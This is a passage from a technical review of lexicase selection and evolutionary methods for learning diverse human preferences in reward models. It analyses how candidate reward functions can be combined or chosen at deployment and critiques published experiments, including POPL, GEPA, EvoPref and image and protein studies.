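Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tested a softer version of this choice. They trained 100 small output layers on one shared language model, then weighted them by how well they predicted a few labelled examples:

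$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of examples that output layer $k$ gets wrong. In the table, choosing the grant response once would give candidate 1 a weight of 0.48, and three such choices on different pairs would give it 0.87. This weighting is more cautious than the calculation above and corresponds to users who answer against their own preference about 27% of the time.

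Counting errors worked better than adding up losses, because a single mislabelled example can produce a huge loss and nearly eliminate a good candidate. On one dataset of questions that a model should decline, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when Lee and colleagues counted errors, but only to 62.3% when they used the loss. The reweighting added less than 1% to the computation. POPL's language-model candidates are also last layers on a shared model, so the same technique should add little computation there, though nobody seems to have tried it.

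No weighting can help a user whose preferences are missing from the set. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, weighting a set of output layers equally gave 50.9% accuracy and fitting the weights to harmlessness examples gave 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. The output layers had all trained on the same general preference data and differed mainly because of random initialisation. It is only a guess, but a set of specialists produced by lexicase selection might do better.

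A short session also leaves much unsettled. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) used language models to simulate students who each asked 24 questions and chose between two answers every time. The answers came from six fixed teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions. The researchers measured how far the displayed answers fell short of the best available one for that student, excluding the unavoidable loss from showing two different styles. Their method, which learned from earlier students as well as the current one, reduced this shortfall by 44–48% compared with random pairs. That figure includes the early questions, when the method had little data on the student. Real users could be easier or harder to match than the simulated ones.

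Learning from earlier users speeds up selection for typical users but can slow it down for a minority. If the developer expects only 10% of users to match candidate 1, a user's first choice of the grant response raises that candidate's probability to 50% instead of 75%.

This approach also relies on people knowing what they want. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may choose the other response, and the chatbot will then stop mentioning the grant to someone who needs it. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues report a related concern that personalisation can narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. Personalisation also reduces privacy, since a chatbot that has matched a student to candidate 1 has in effect inferred that student's income.

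### Taking a low quantile

A developer who knows nothing about the user can rank each response by a low quantile of the rewards the surviving functions give it, which is close to the worst reward any group would give. This is the cautious ranking from distributional preference learning, applied to a set of complete reward functions. For their language-model test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues drew 100 functions from the last generation, subtracted each function's median reward, and used the 10th percentile. This made the rewards slightly less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

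In the table, the lowest reward is −1 for the grant response and −3 for the other, so everyone gets the grant response, even though three quarters of users want the other one. Candidate 1's −3 acts as a veto. This makes sense if the other response would seriously harm low-income students, but candidate 1 could equally well have learned the −3 from a few mistaken labels.

The size of a reward is a poor guide to the size of the harm, because the scale of a candidate's rewards has no effect on pass/fail selection. If candidate 1's rewards were 0.1 and −0.3, it would rank every pair as before, but the lowest rewards would be −1 and −0.3, and everyone would get the other response. Subtracting the median doesn't correct this, because it shifts the rewards without changing their spread. The mean has the same weakness, since tripling candidate 1's rewards would make the grant response win on average.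 The developer can stop arbitrary scales from deciding the choice by dividing each candidate's rewards by their spread over a common set of responses, but this still doesn't show who cares more.

The veto also has a sharp threshold. With 100 functions, a group needs about ten of them to pull down the 10th percentile. If its specialists make up 5% of the population, a random draw of 100 includes at least ten about 3% of the time. That chance rises to 55% if they make up 10% of the population, and to 99.8% if they make up 20%. A small minority therefore usually has no influence, while a slightly larger one can block a response for everybody.

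Low quantiles also favour answers that no candidate scores very low. Suppose a third response just tells students to ask their school counsellor, and all four candidates score it −0.5. It has the best worst case of the three, so the chatbot would give it to everyone, even though every candidate scores one of the other two higher.

A set of complete reward functions has one advantage over a separate spread for each response. Suppose responses $a$ and $b$ are each worth 10 to one group and 0 to another, and $c$ is worth 0 to the first group and 10 to the second. The lowest reward for every response is 0, but a conversation that contains $a$ and $b$ gives the groups 20 and 0, while one that contains $a$ and $c$ gives them 10 each. A developer can detect this difference by adding up the rewards under each candidate before taking the lowest total. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues make the same point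 about sequences of actions, where one person's preferences affect every step.

### Drawing a candidate at random

In their 2025 paper on calibrated reward ensembles, Halpern and colleagues suggest drawing candidates at random as one way to deploy a set, particularly for creative work, where variety is useful in itself. If the chatbot draws a new candidate for each response, a low-income student has a 94% chance of seeing the grant response at least once in ten tries. If it draws one candidate per user and keeps it, three quarters of low-income students never see the grant response.

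Random draws satisfy fewer people overall than following the majority. Low-income students get the response they want 25% of the time and everyone else does 75% of the time, for an overall rate of 62.5%. Always giving the response the majority prefers would satisfy 75%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates the equivalent loss from letting a randomly drawn person decide. It was 15.7% of total welfare on a dataset about allocating kidneys, where people mostly differed in how strongly they held the same preferences, and 26.0% on Community Alignment, where their preferences were more often opposed.

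The draw is fair to groups only if the candidates' shares match the groups' shares, and comparisons don't always contain enough information to ensure this. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that different populations can produce identical comparisons. For example, half of one population might rank three responses $a, b, c$ and the other half $c, b, a$. In a second population, half rank them $b, a, c$ and half $c, a, b$. Every pair splits 50/50 in both, but $a$ is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

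Lexicase selection can make the mismatch worse. In the earlier example with a strong compromise, a minority supplied 10% of the comparisons, but its specialist was chosen in only 1.1% of selection events. If this leaves 11 specialists in a final population of 1,000, a random draw will pick one about 1% of the time. A developer who first reduces the population to 100 random candidates has a 31% chance of discarding all 11.

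### Returning a single candidate

In the table, candidate 1 passes 25% of the labels on the pair and the others pass 75%, so a developer who keeps the candidate with the best average will discard candidate 1. GEPA also ends by returning the prompt with the best average. This suits Agrawal and colleagues' goal of doing well on average over a range of tasks, but it may discard all the specialists that GEPA kept during the search.

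The loss is easy to avoid because GEPA keeps every accepted prompt in its pool and records each prompt's score on every validation instance. A developer could return the whole pool with these scores and leave the choice until later.

The deployer could also choose a candidate deliberately. The archive in EvoPref, the adapter method of Guo and colleagues, typically holds 100 to 300 adapters with different combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A company that runs a children's homework service could pick one with a high harmlessness score and accept a less helpful model. Candidates selected on human comparisons don't have such labels, so the deployer would have to look at the responses on which the candidates disagree and work out what each candidate favours.

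Candidate 4 looks like a compromise because its rewards for the two responses differ by only 1. If the developer trains a language model on it with $\beta = 1$, and the starting model writes both responses equally often, the trained model writes the grant response 27% of the time, compared with 5% for candidate 3. Stronger optimisation removes most of this benefit, and with pass/fail selection the size of the reward gap may be an accident.

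### Who decides

Whenever the chatbot must give everybody the same response, the developer has to combine the candidates' rankings, and the aggregation problem that lexicase selection avoided comes back. The candidates have now taken the annotators' place as voters. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Suppose the voters are 23 surviving reward models:

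| Number of candidates | Ranking of the responses |
|---|---|
| 4 | $a, b, c$ |
| 4 | $a, c, b$ |
| 9 | $b, c, a$ |
| 4 | $c, a, b$ |
| 2 | $c, b, a$ |

The Borda count picks $c$. Instant runoff, which eliminates the response with the fewest first places and compares the remaining two, picks $a$. Majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. A third rule, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest of these majorities and picks $b$.

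There is also no perfect rule for making the choice. Arrow's 1951 theorem covers rules that combine any collection of individual rankings of three or more alternatives into one collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair using only the voters' preferences on that pair, one voter must be a dictator. A random draw from the set can make a different candidate the dictator each time.

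Another problem with voting among candidates is that the number on each side depends on the selection process. In the compromise example, the minority has 1.1% of the votes because of that process, not because anyone decided it should.

Sometimes the chatbot can avoid the choice by giving both responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using voting rules to pick several answers and listing them together. This is probably the best solution for the Pell Grant, because a high-income student loses only a few seconds reading a paragraph about it. Giving both responses doesn't work when one group wants a short answer or a refusal.

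Another option is to build a separate system for each group. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. They warn that splitting up can divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may come into conflict.

The best argument for keeping the set of candidates is that somebody will choose between the conflicting preferences anyway. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object to fixing the trade-off before training, because engineers then have to guess how their weights will affect the system's behaviour. The engineers also make decisions that belong to others, such as how much flood risk to accept in return for hydroelectric power. If a government has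 several trained policies, it can see what each one would do before choosing, and it can switch to another without retraining if its priorities change.

This argument is stronger for reservoirs than for chatbots. Flood risk and power output are named quantities that a minister can weigh, while a set of 1,000 reward models may be as hard to interpret as the averaged loss. The choice becomes explicit only if the developer groups similar candidates, shows typical responses from each group, and records who chose which candidate and why. Making the choice explicit still doesn't give low-income students a say unless someone consults them.

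### Harmful preferences in the set

Lexicase selection also protects preferences that a developer would rather not serve. Suppose a few annotators consistently prefer answers that belittle poor applicants. A candidate that fits this preference can survive for the same reason as the low-income students' candidate, because it does best on comparisons that most of the population fails. An averaged loss would probably have suppressed it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that catering to particular groups could reinforce existing prejudices and call for safeguards and continual audits.

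The damage such a candidate does depends on how the developer uses the set. If it makes up 1% of the candidates and the chatbot draws at random, it produces about 10,000 of every million responses, for people who never asked for them. If the developer instead matches each user to a candidate using that user's comparisons, the candidate mostly reaches users who share the preference, though a user could also seek it out on purpose. Lee and colleagues recognise this risk in their own method and recommend filtering the examples that users supply. They add that developers can log and audit the examples and the resulting weights. Choosing by a low quantile lets other groups block belittling answers, but a large enough hostile group could block respectful ones the same way.

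Pruning outliers, which Halpern and colleagues consider for calibrated ensembles, is not a good solution here. If the groups differ on one pair in ten and agree on the rest, candidate 1 disagrees with a random annotator 7.5% of the time, and the majority's candidates do 2.5% of the time. A candidate that belittled poor applicants and had as many supporters as candidate 1 could disagree just as often, so the disagreement rate would not distinguish the two.

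The developer therefore needs a separate standard for what is unacceptable. One option is to write a fixed set of comparisons about abuse, dangerous instructions and similar matters, and remove every candidate that fails them, however many annotators it represents. The developer should run this check on the final candidates, because POPL adds noise after the last selection. People will disagree about which comparisons to include, and lexicase selection can't resolve that disagreement.

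## Experiments on specialists and generalists

Outside preference learning, researchers have used lexicase selection to evolve programs, formulas, image classifiers and protein structures, and some have tested whether it succeeds because it chooses specialists. In nearly all of this work, the cases are compatible.

### Removing specialists from evolving programs

The early evidence came from one run of a search for a program that replaces spaces with line breaks. Helmuth and colleagues report that one parent produced 45 different correct programs in a single generation. The parent's total error was in the worst quarter of its generation, and the grandparent's was nearly the worst in its generation. Tournament selection would almost certainly have selected neither.

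In 2019 they tested whether specialist parents matter in general. Before each round of parent selection, they ranked the population by total error and let only the best part reproduce, varying that part from 10% to 100% of the population. This filter identifies specialists only indirectly, by their high total error. But lexicase selection chooses only candidates that are best or tied for best on some case, so any candidate it would have chosen but the filter removed was among the best in the population on at least one case.

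The test used eight exercises from introductory programming textbooks. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for up to 300 generations, and succeeded only if it produced a program that passed all the training cases and then a larger set of unseen ones. In earlier work, lexicase selection had solved some of these exercises in more than 75 of 100 runs and others in about 25.

With lexicase selection, fewer runs succeeded as the filter got stricter. This relationship was statistically significant on all eight exercises with lexicase selection and on none with tournaments of seven. Even when only the best tenth of the population could reproduce, the success rate of tournament selection changed significantly on only one exercise. In theory, about 48% of tournament winners come from outside that tenth, so the filter removed almost half of the usual parents with little effect on the success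 rate.

This is good evidence that specialists help, but the strictest filter also cut the number of possible parents from 1,000 to 100, and some of the drop in performance could come from that smaller choice. Helmuth and colleagues didn't run a control that removed the same number at random. The strictest filter also removed many candidates that had fairly good totals and were hardly specialists.

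Lexicase selection chose few parents with poor totals. It took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population, compared with 3.3% for tournament selection. On many exercises, the average rank of its parents improved during the run, so it relied on specialists most at the beginning.

Variety alone doesn't explain the benefit of specialists. On seven of the eight exercises, a stricter filter reduced the share of programs with distinct outputs. On the eighth, where the task is to average a list of numbers, filtering increased this share, but fewer runs succeeded.

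The experiment suggests that filtering candidates by average accuracy before lexicase selection is risky for preference data. If a minority's specialists make up 5% of the candidates and have the lowest averages, a filter that keeps the best 95% removes all of them. In the programming exercises, a similarly mild filter left most specialists in place.

### Tournaments on changing subsets

A later experiment casts doubt on whether lexicase selection is needed to get these benefits. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared ε-lexicase selection with seven-candidate tournaments on three synthetic regression problems and four that used real data, such as car prices. Each run had 500 candidate formulas and lasted 2,000 generations, with 30 runs per setting.

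They tested both methods on all the training cases and on 10% subsets drawn either at random or by informed down-sampling. The problems were small. Those with 100 data points had 70 training cases, so each subset contained only seven. All runs had the same number of generations, so the runs with subsets used a tenth as many evaluations.

When both methods used all the training cases, tournament selection did significantly worse than ε-lexicase selection on two of the three synthetic problems. With 10% subsets, the two methods performed similarly at every noise level tested. On the real data, ε-lexicase selection was slightly better on the two problems with the fewest input variables, while tournament selection on subsets had the best median error on the other two. Tournament selection on subsets also took about 40% less time than ε-lexicase selection on subsets.

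Using subsets of the cases helped partly by reducing overfitting. The gap between training and test error shrank, especially with many irrelevant input variables, and the formulas grew less. When one synthetic problem had only five input variables, all relevant, both methods did better with the full set of cases.

Changing subsets also give specialists a chance to win, which Spector's example with five programs illustrates. Suppose the program with the lowest total error always becomes the parent, and a random draw settles ties. This table compares totals over all four cases with totals over two randomly chosen cases:

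| Program | Chance with all four cases | Chance with two random cases | Chance under lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Program 4 has the worst average of the five but the lowest total on cases 1 and 2, so it wins whenever the subset contains just those two. Program 2, the compromise, is almost never selected. Averaging over a small random subset gives results close to those of lexicase selection here, even though each decision still uses a total.

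The diversity measurements fit this explanation. Geiger and colleagues measured the share of candidates with distinct rows of errors. This share was lowest for tournaments on all the cases and highest for ε-lexicase selection on all the cases. Using subsets of the cases raised it for tournaments almost to the level of ε-lexicase selection, but lowered it for ε-lexicase selection itself.

The key difference is that all the tournaments in a generation use the same subset, while lexicase selection shuffles the cases again for every parent. This may not matter much on a regression problem, because if one generation favours formulas that fit small values and the next favours those that fit large ones, a descendant can fit both.

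It would matter a lot if the cases contradicted each other, which the study didn't test. Suppose a minority supplied 10% of the comparisons, and its specialists disagreed with the majority's on every comparison. In a random subset of seven comparisons, the minority's specialists have the better total only if at least four come from the minority, which happens in about 0.3% of generations. In any other generation, a minority specialist wins a tournament only if all seven entrants are minority specialists.

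Even if these specialists made up half of a population of 500, they would win only about four tournaments in such a generation and almost certainly none in the next. Lexicase selection on all the comparisons would select them as parents about 50 times in every generation, even if only one copy were left. But ε-lexicase selection on the same subsets wouldn't protect them, for the reason given earlier for small shared batches.

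Using a separate subset of comparisons for each tournament would help the minority's specialist only if the subsets were tiny. The specialist has the better total on 10% of subsets of one comparison, 2.8% of subsets of three and 0.3% of subsets of seven. With subsets of one, the tournament becomes the first step of lexicase selection.

### Other comparisons on regression

Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to regression and note that other work on evolving programs still favours lexicase selection when both methods use subsets. Results on regression also vary. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* describes an earlier comparison of 18 combinations of selection and subset methods on 26 regression problems, in which ε-lexicase selection with random subsets did best overall.

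The same paper reports a new comparison, without subsets, of ε-lexicase selection and tournaments of three on six regression problems, with 500 candidates, 50 generations and 21 runs each. ε-lexicase selection had significantly lower test error on all the problems except house prices. This is consistent with the results of Geiger and colleagues, whose tournaments caught up only when they used subsets.

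However, a badly chosen tolerance can reverse the advantage. In another part of the study, language models wrote the selection code. GPT-4o always wrote tournament selection when it had no access to research papers. With access, it wrote ε-lexicase selection 76% of the time and plain lexicase selection in most other cases, and test error rose significantly on three of the six problems. On one of them, median test error rose from 218 to 1,085. None of its ε-lexicase programs used the median absolute deviation to set the tolerance, and most used a fixed tolerance of 0.1 or less, although earlier tuning on the same problems had found that 1 or 5 worked best.

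Another 2026 study compared lexicase selection with methods based on dominance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression*, evolved input features for linear models on 58 real datasets. They used 200 candidates, 100 generations and 30 runs per dataset, usually with only 100 training examples. They tried three ways of choosing parents:

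- ε-lexicase selection on the errors for individual training examples, with an automatic tolerance.
- Dominance-based tournaments, which draw two candidates and choose the one that dominates the other. If neither does, they choose at random.
- Pareto tournaments, which draw 10% of the population and keep every candidate that no other in the draw dominates.

According to the paper's text, lexicase selection predicted unseen data significantly better than dominance-based tournaments on 13 datasets and significantly worse on 5. Compared with Pareto tournaments, it was significantly better on 10 and worse on 2. The paper's results table swaps these figures between the two comparisons. Either way, lexicase selection was better on more datasets than it was worse, but at least 40 of the 58 datasets showed no significant difference in each comparison. Pareto tournaments were also much faster, partly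 because they favoured simpler candidates that took less time to evaluate.

These results don't show how lexicase selection compares with dominance on individual cases. Both kinds of tournament judged candidates on two aggregate scores: an overall prediction error and a penalty for models that bend sharply between nearby data points. A specialist could therefore score badly on prediction error even if it was the best candidate on many examples.

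Zhang and colleagues suggest that lexicase selection finds features that work for particular examples, and that crossover then combines these features into better models. Their explanation agrees with the experiment on evolving programs, but they didn't test it by removing specialists. In all three versions, the two aggregate scores also decided which parents and offspring survived to the next generation, so a specialist could produce offspring under lexicase selection and then be eliminated for poor aggregate scores.

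### Image classifiers

Ding and Spector tested gradient lexicase selection on three image datasets and seven network designs, using four copies of each network. Test accuracy was higher than with ordinary training in 17 of the 21 combinations and lower in the other 4. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.39 percentage points to a gain of 0.68.

Part of the gain might come from training four copies, whichever one they kept. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, they therefore repeated the training with two other rules. One kept a random copy, and the other kept the copy with the best average accuracy. These are the test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

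| Network | Ordinary training | Random copy | Best average | Lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.85 | 92.97 | 93.12 | 93.40 |
| ResNet18 | 94.82 | 94.99 | 94.90 | 95.35 |
| ResNet50 | 94.63 | 94.75 | 94.77 | 94.98 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.06 | 95.13 | 95.12 | 95.38 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.37 | 94.02 | 93.91 | 93.97 |
| SENet18 | 94.69 | 95.04 | 95.01 | 95.37 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 92.60 | 92.77 | 92.83 | 93.00 |
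| Mean | 94.15 | 94.24 | 94.24 | 94.49 |

Choosing the best average did no better than choosing at random. Lexicase selection added about a quarter of a percentage point and beat the best-average rule for every network, though only narrowly for MobileNetV2, where ordinary training did best. Ding and Spector suggest that this much smaller network had little capacity left to improve.

It is less clear that specialists caused the gain. Populations of two did about as well as populations of eight. With two copies, selection depends on the first image that at least one of them gets wrong. If only one copy is right, it wins, and if both are wrong, the winner is chosen at random. The more accurate copy is therefore slightly more likely to win, which makes the rule a mixture of the random and best-average rules. It would be surprising if this mixture did much better than either. The differences are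 small and each result comes from three runs, so chance may explain some of the gain.

### Prompts

GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method, favours prompts that are best or tied for best on many test instances. Agrawal and colleagues designed this rule because they argue that always revising the prompt with the best average score can leave the search stuck at a local optimum.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one prompt solves 70 of 100 problems, and revising it no longer helps. Another solves 60, including 15 that the first fails. A search that always revises the prompt with the best average would never return to the second one. GEPA would choose the second prompt 47% of the time, so it could still build on whatever solves those 15 problems.

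Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks that included mathematics, following instructions and answering questions from several documents. With an eight-billion-parameter model, GEPA scored 6% higher on average than a reinforcement learning method that ran the system 24,000 times, and it needed up to 35 times fewer runs. Across tasks and models, GEPA improved on the starting prompts by 13% in total, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, another method for improving prompts.

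These figures compare complete systems, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the selection rule by itself. GEPA also gives a language model detailed written feedback about each failure, which could account for much of the gain. Success on these tasks doesn't depend on who is asking, so a prompt that combines the strengths of two others can score better on every task.

### What the experiments measured

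Most of these studies judge a single final product, usually by its average performance:

| Study | Final product | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Helmuth and colleagues | A program that passes every training case | Passing every unseen case |
| Geiger and colleagues | The formula with the lowest average error in training | Average error on unseen cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model with the lowest combined error and penalty | Accuracy of predictions on unseen cases |
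| Ding and Spector | One network | Accuracy on unseen images |
| Agrawal and colleagues | The prompt with the best average | Average score on unseen instances |

The programming exercises set a stricter standard than an average score, but as Helmuth and colleagues point out, a program that passes every case is by definition a generalist. Specialists helped to produce it but were not needed afterwards, so the success rates would have been the same if every specialist had disappeared from the population just before the end of the search.

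The diversity figures don't show whether specialists survived either, because they measure how many candidates behave differently, not what each is good at. If 1,000 reward models all sided with the majority but each failed a different easy comparison, they would get the highest possible diversity score, yet none would rank the grant response as the low-income students do. The earlier test with 100 contradictory objectives is more relevant because it counted the specialists in the final population.

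The evidence on building generalists applies when the prompt reveals the context behind a preference. When the context is hidden, an experiment has to test whether the minority's specialist still exists at the end.

### Variety in protein structures

*MGPO* measured variety in the final product as well as quality. Its language model predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. During training, the model proposes eight structures for each protein, and an evolutionary search creates 56 variants of them. The model then learns from a selection of the proposals and variants.

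The study tried nine search methods, including the ε-lexicase version mentioned earlier. In a preliminary comparison without training, each method had a population of eight and could evaluate eight new structures per protein. An ordinary genetic algorithm produced the highest average quality, while a method that chooses sets of good but dissimilar structures found the best individual structures. The lexicase version led on neither measure. The main experiments used a method other than lexicase selection, so their gains aren't evidence for it.

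Those experiments are still relevant because they show how a shared average can work against unusual candidates. Reinforcement learning usually makes an output more likely if its reward is above some average. Suppose one family of structures has an average reward of 0.5 and the whole set of variants averages 0.7. A new member of this family that scores 0.6 is better than the family's average, but training against the overall average makes it less likely. Between 19% and 26% of the variants were in this position, and the share grew as training went on.

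*MGPO* instead sorts the variants into three groups by structure and compares each one with the average of its own group. This table compares it with a version that used one average but was otherwise the same:

| Measure on 183 test proteins | One average for all variants | Separate average for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the known structure (lDDT, maximum 1) | 0.7145 | 0.7427 |
| Average difference between the model's structures for one protein | 0.1205 | 0.1518 |
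| Proteins for which the model lost over half its initial variety | 25.6% | 5.8% |

A less common kind of structure can thus survive training when the algorithm no longer compares it with all the others. Personalised methods for training language models apply the same idea by comparing each response with others for the same preference group. But *MGPO* can form its groups from the structures themselves, whereas prompts may not reveal a preference group, since two students with opposite preferences may have written identical ones. *MGPO* also rewards every structure for resembling the same known protein, so no variant scores well by giving one group what another rejects.

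## Experiments on conflicting preferences

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on four problems in which two sets of preferences conflict. These seem to be the only published tests of lexicase selection on conflicting preferences. A program generated the preferences for three of the problems, and for the fourth, people chose under two different instructions. The figures here come from the paper's February 2025 version. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists the work as a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper.

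### A synthetic test with two equal groups

The simplest test uses a value function from Siththaranjan and colleagues. Every option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. The hidden context $z$ is 0 for half the annotators and 1 for the other half. Both groups value an option below 0.8 at $a$. An option of 0.8 or more is worth $2a$ to the group with $z = 1$ and 0 to the other group. In 64% of randomly drawn pairs, both options are below 0.8 and the groups agree. In 32% of pairs, one option lies on each side of 0.8 and the groups disagree.

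An averaged loss would put the contested options in the middle of the ranking, where neither group wants them. The contested options have Borda counts between 0.45 and 0.55, about the same as an option at 0.4. An option just below 0.8 has a Borda count of 0.90.

POPL evolved 100 reward functions for 100 generations. The researchers then used some preferences from each of the two groups to pick one function for that group, and each function matched its group's true values. The comparison method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), also examined about 10,000 functions, but these included a good one only for the group that likes high numbers.

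B-REx samples reward functions in proportion to the probability that each assigns to all the labels together. With 2,048 comparisons, a function whose average loss is 0.01 lower is almost 800 million times as probable. B-REx therefore behaves much like an averaged loss with a little spread around its minimum, so it isn't surprising that it lost one of the groups.

This is decent evidence that lexicase selection can keep the functions of two equally large groups. The problem also suits POPL, because a smooth function of one number can't rank 0.90 above 0.50 and also 0.51 above 0.91. No such candidate can memorise both groups' labels, so the gap in POPL's theorem doesn't matter here.

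### Grid world and robot arm

In the grid task, an agent has to reach a goal through one of two doors, and each group prefers a different door. POPL's population contained policies for both doors, while the comparison method, MultiCPL, lacked a policy for one of the groups.

MultiCPL was a weak baseline. It trains the last layer of 500 policies with Contrastive Preference Learning, a gradient method that learns a policy directly from comparisons. Each policy trains for 20 steps on the pooled preferences of both groups. All 500 minimise the same averaged loss, so they differ only by chance. A method that clusters annotators or comparisons would have been a much harder test.

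The robot arm experiment uses one reward for a group that favours speed and another for a group that favours safety. The speed group's reward includes a penalty of $10/T$ for every step before the arm completes its task, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps. The safety group's reward includes a penalty of 10 times the angular speed of the joints. Each reward also includes the other group's penalty, with a weight of 0.1 instead of 10. The two groups conflict only partly, because both favour a quick and smooth movement.

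Over ten random seeds, POPL's best policy for each group tended to do better than MultiCPL's. POPL also found better compromises, which fits the earlier calculation in which a good compromise can win many selection events under pass/fail scores.

Comparing the best member of each population favours whichever population varies more. The best of 500 draws from a normal distribution is typically about three standard deviations above the mean, so if two populations have the same average performance, the more varied one will have the better best member, even without selection. Unlike MultiCPL, POPL adds random noise in every generation. None of the four tests included a third population with the same noise but no lexicase selection, or replaced lexicase selection with another selection rule, so they can't separate the effect of lexicase selection from that of the noise.

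### Helpful and harmless labels

The fourth test used real human choices from Anthropic's data, about half made for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. This was the Llama 2 run described earlier, in which 100 of the evolved last layers each gave every response a reward, and the response's score was either the mean or the 10th percentile of those rewards.

The jailbreak rate is the share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful response gets a higher reward than the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons on which the rewards agree with the annotator's choice. All the published jailbreak rates correspond to whole numbers out of 187 prompts, so the table also gives those counts:

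| Method | Jailbreak rate | Prompts out of 187 | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 98 | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 7 | 49.5% |
| Ordinary training, all labels | 25.1% | 47 | 68.2% |
| B-REx, mean | 28.3% | 53 | 67.5% |
| B-REx, 10th percentile | 27.8% | 52 | 50.4% |
| Ten-value distributional learning, mean | 32.1% | 60 | 66.2% |
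| Ten-value distributional learning, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 25 | 66.2% |
| POPL, mean | 17.6% | 33 | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 28 | 65.7% |

When every method used its mean reward, POPL had the lowest jailbreak rate of the methods trained on all the labels. It ranked the harmful response higher on 14 fewer prompts than ordinary training did, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2.1 points lower. With the cautious rules, distributional preference learning, which trains one model by gradient descent, did better than POPL on both measures. Its lead was only three prompts and half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, but POPL still has no demonstrated advantage over this simpler method.

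The advantage of complete reward functions over distributional learning, described earlier, appears only in sequences. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues themselves say it doesn't matter when a reward model scores single responses. Yet they compared POPL with distributional learning only on single responses, not on the grid and robot tasks, where POPL should have had the advantage.

The table gives results only for the 100 reward functions combined. If the population had kept specialists, some functions should resemble the model trained on harmlessness labels and others the model trained on helpfulness labels. Plotting the two measures for each function would have shown whether they do.

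The cautious rule changed the count by five prompts for POPL and by 35 for the ten-value model, which weakly suggests that the 100 functions mostly agreed with each other. But a population of real specialists could also show a small change, because those that favour helpfulness would give low rewards to refusals and so lower the safe response's score too.

Even a perfect result here would be little evidence about minorities, because the two sets of labels come from two instructions, not from two groups of people with different wishes, and are about equally large. The table has no accuracy figure for ordinary harmlessness comparisons, so its only results on the harmlessness side of the conflict are for jailbreaks. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on POPL's rewards. They changed only the last layer of a model from 2023, whose features already came from training on pooled labels.

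Together, the four tests make it plausible that lexicase selection can keep two opposed preferences of similar strength. None of them includes a small minority of real annotators. In some, the researchers needed group-labelled preferences to pick the right candidates at the end.

### EvoPref and prompt clusters

EvoPref, which Guo and colleagues presented at the evolutionary computation conference GECCO in 2026, is a larger test of whether a population keeps more variety than gradient training. It evolves adapters for the language model Mistral-7B and selects them with NSGA-II, not lexicase selection. Its main measure, coverage, is the share of 50 clusters of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%. RewardBench is a benchmark of preference judgments. These are medians over 30 runs:

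| Method | Coverage | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Preference Optimization | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| ORPO, the gradient method with the best coverage | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Random search | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| CMA-ES, an evolution strategy using one weighted sum | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| SMS-EMOA, another evolutionary method for several objectives | 78.2% | 74.8% |
| EvoPref without its archive | 71.2% | 73.1% |
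| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 75.5% |

EvoPref's coverage was 12.5 percentage points higher than ORPO's, with nearly the same benchmark quality. The whole advantage disappeared when Guo and colleagues removed crowding distance. The algorithm therefore has to protect candidates that differ from the rest, in addition to maintaining a population. EvoPref also had higher coverage on 500 real user queries from another dataset, at 79.8% compared with 67.1% for ORPO.

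But coverage counts clusters of prompts rather than people. Questions about paying for college might form one cluster, whoever asks them. A model that always gave the majority's preferred answer could cover all 50 clusters and never mention the Pell Grant. High coverage also doesn't require much learning, since random search covered more clusters than Direct Preference Optimization even though random search's RewardBench accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

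It isn't clear how Guo and colleagues calculated coverage for a whole archive of adapters. With 50 clusters, coverage in one run has to be a multiple of two percentage points, so the median of 30 runs has to be a whole number. The reported 82.5% isn't a whole number, so the calculation must include some further averaging, perhaps over adapters.

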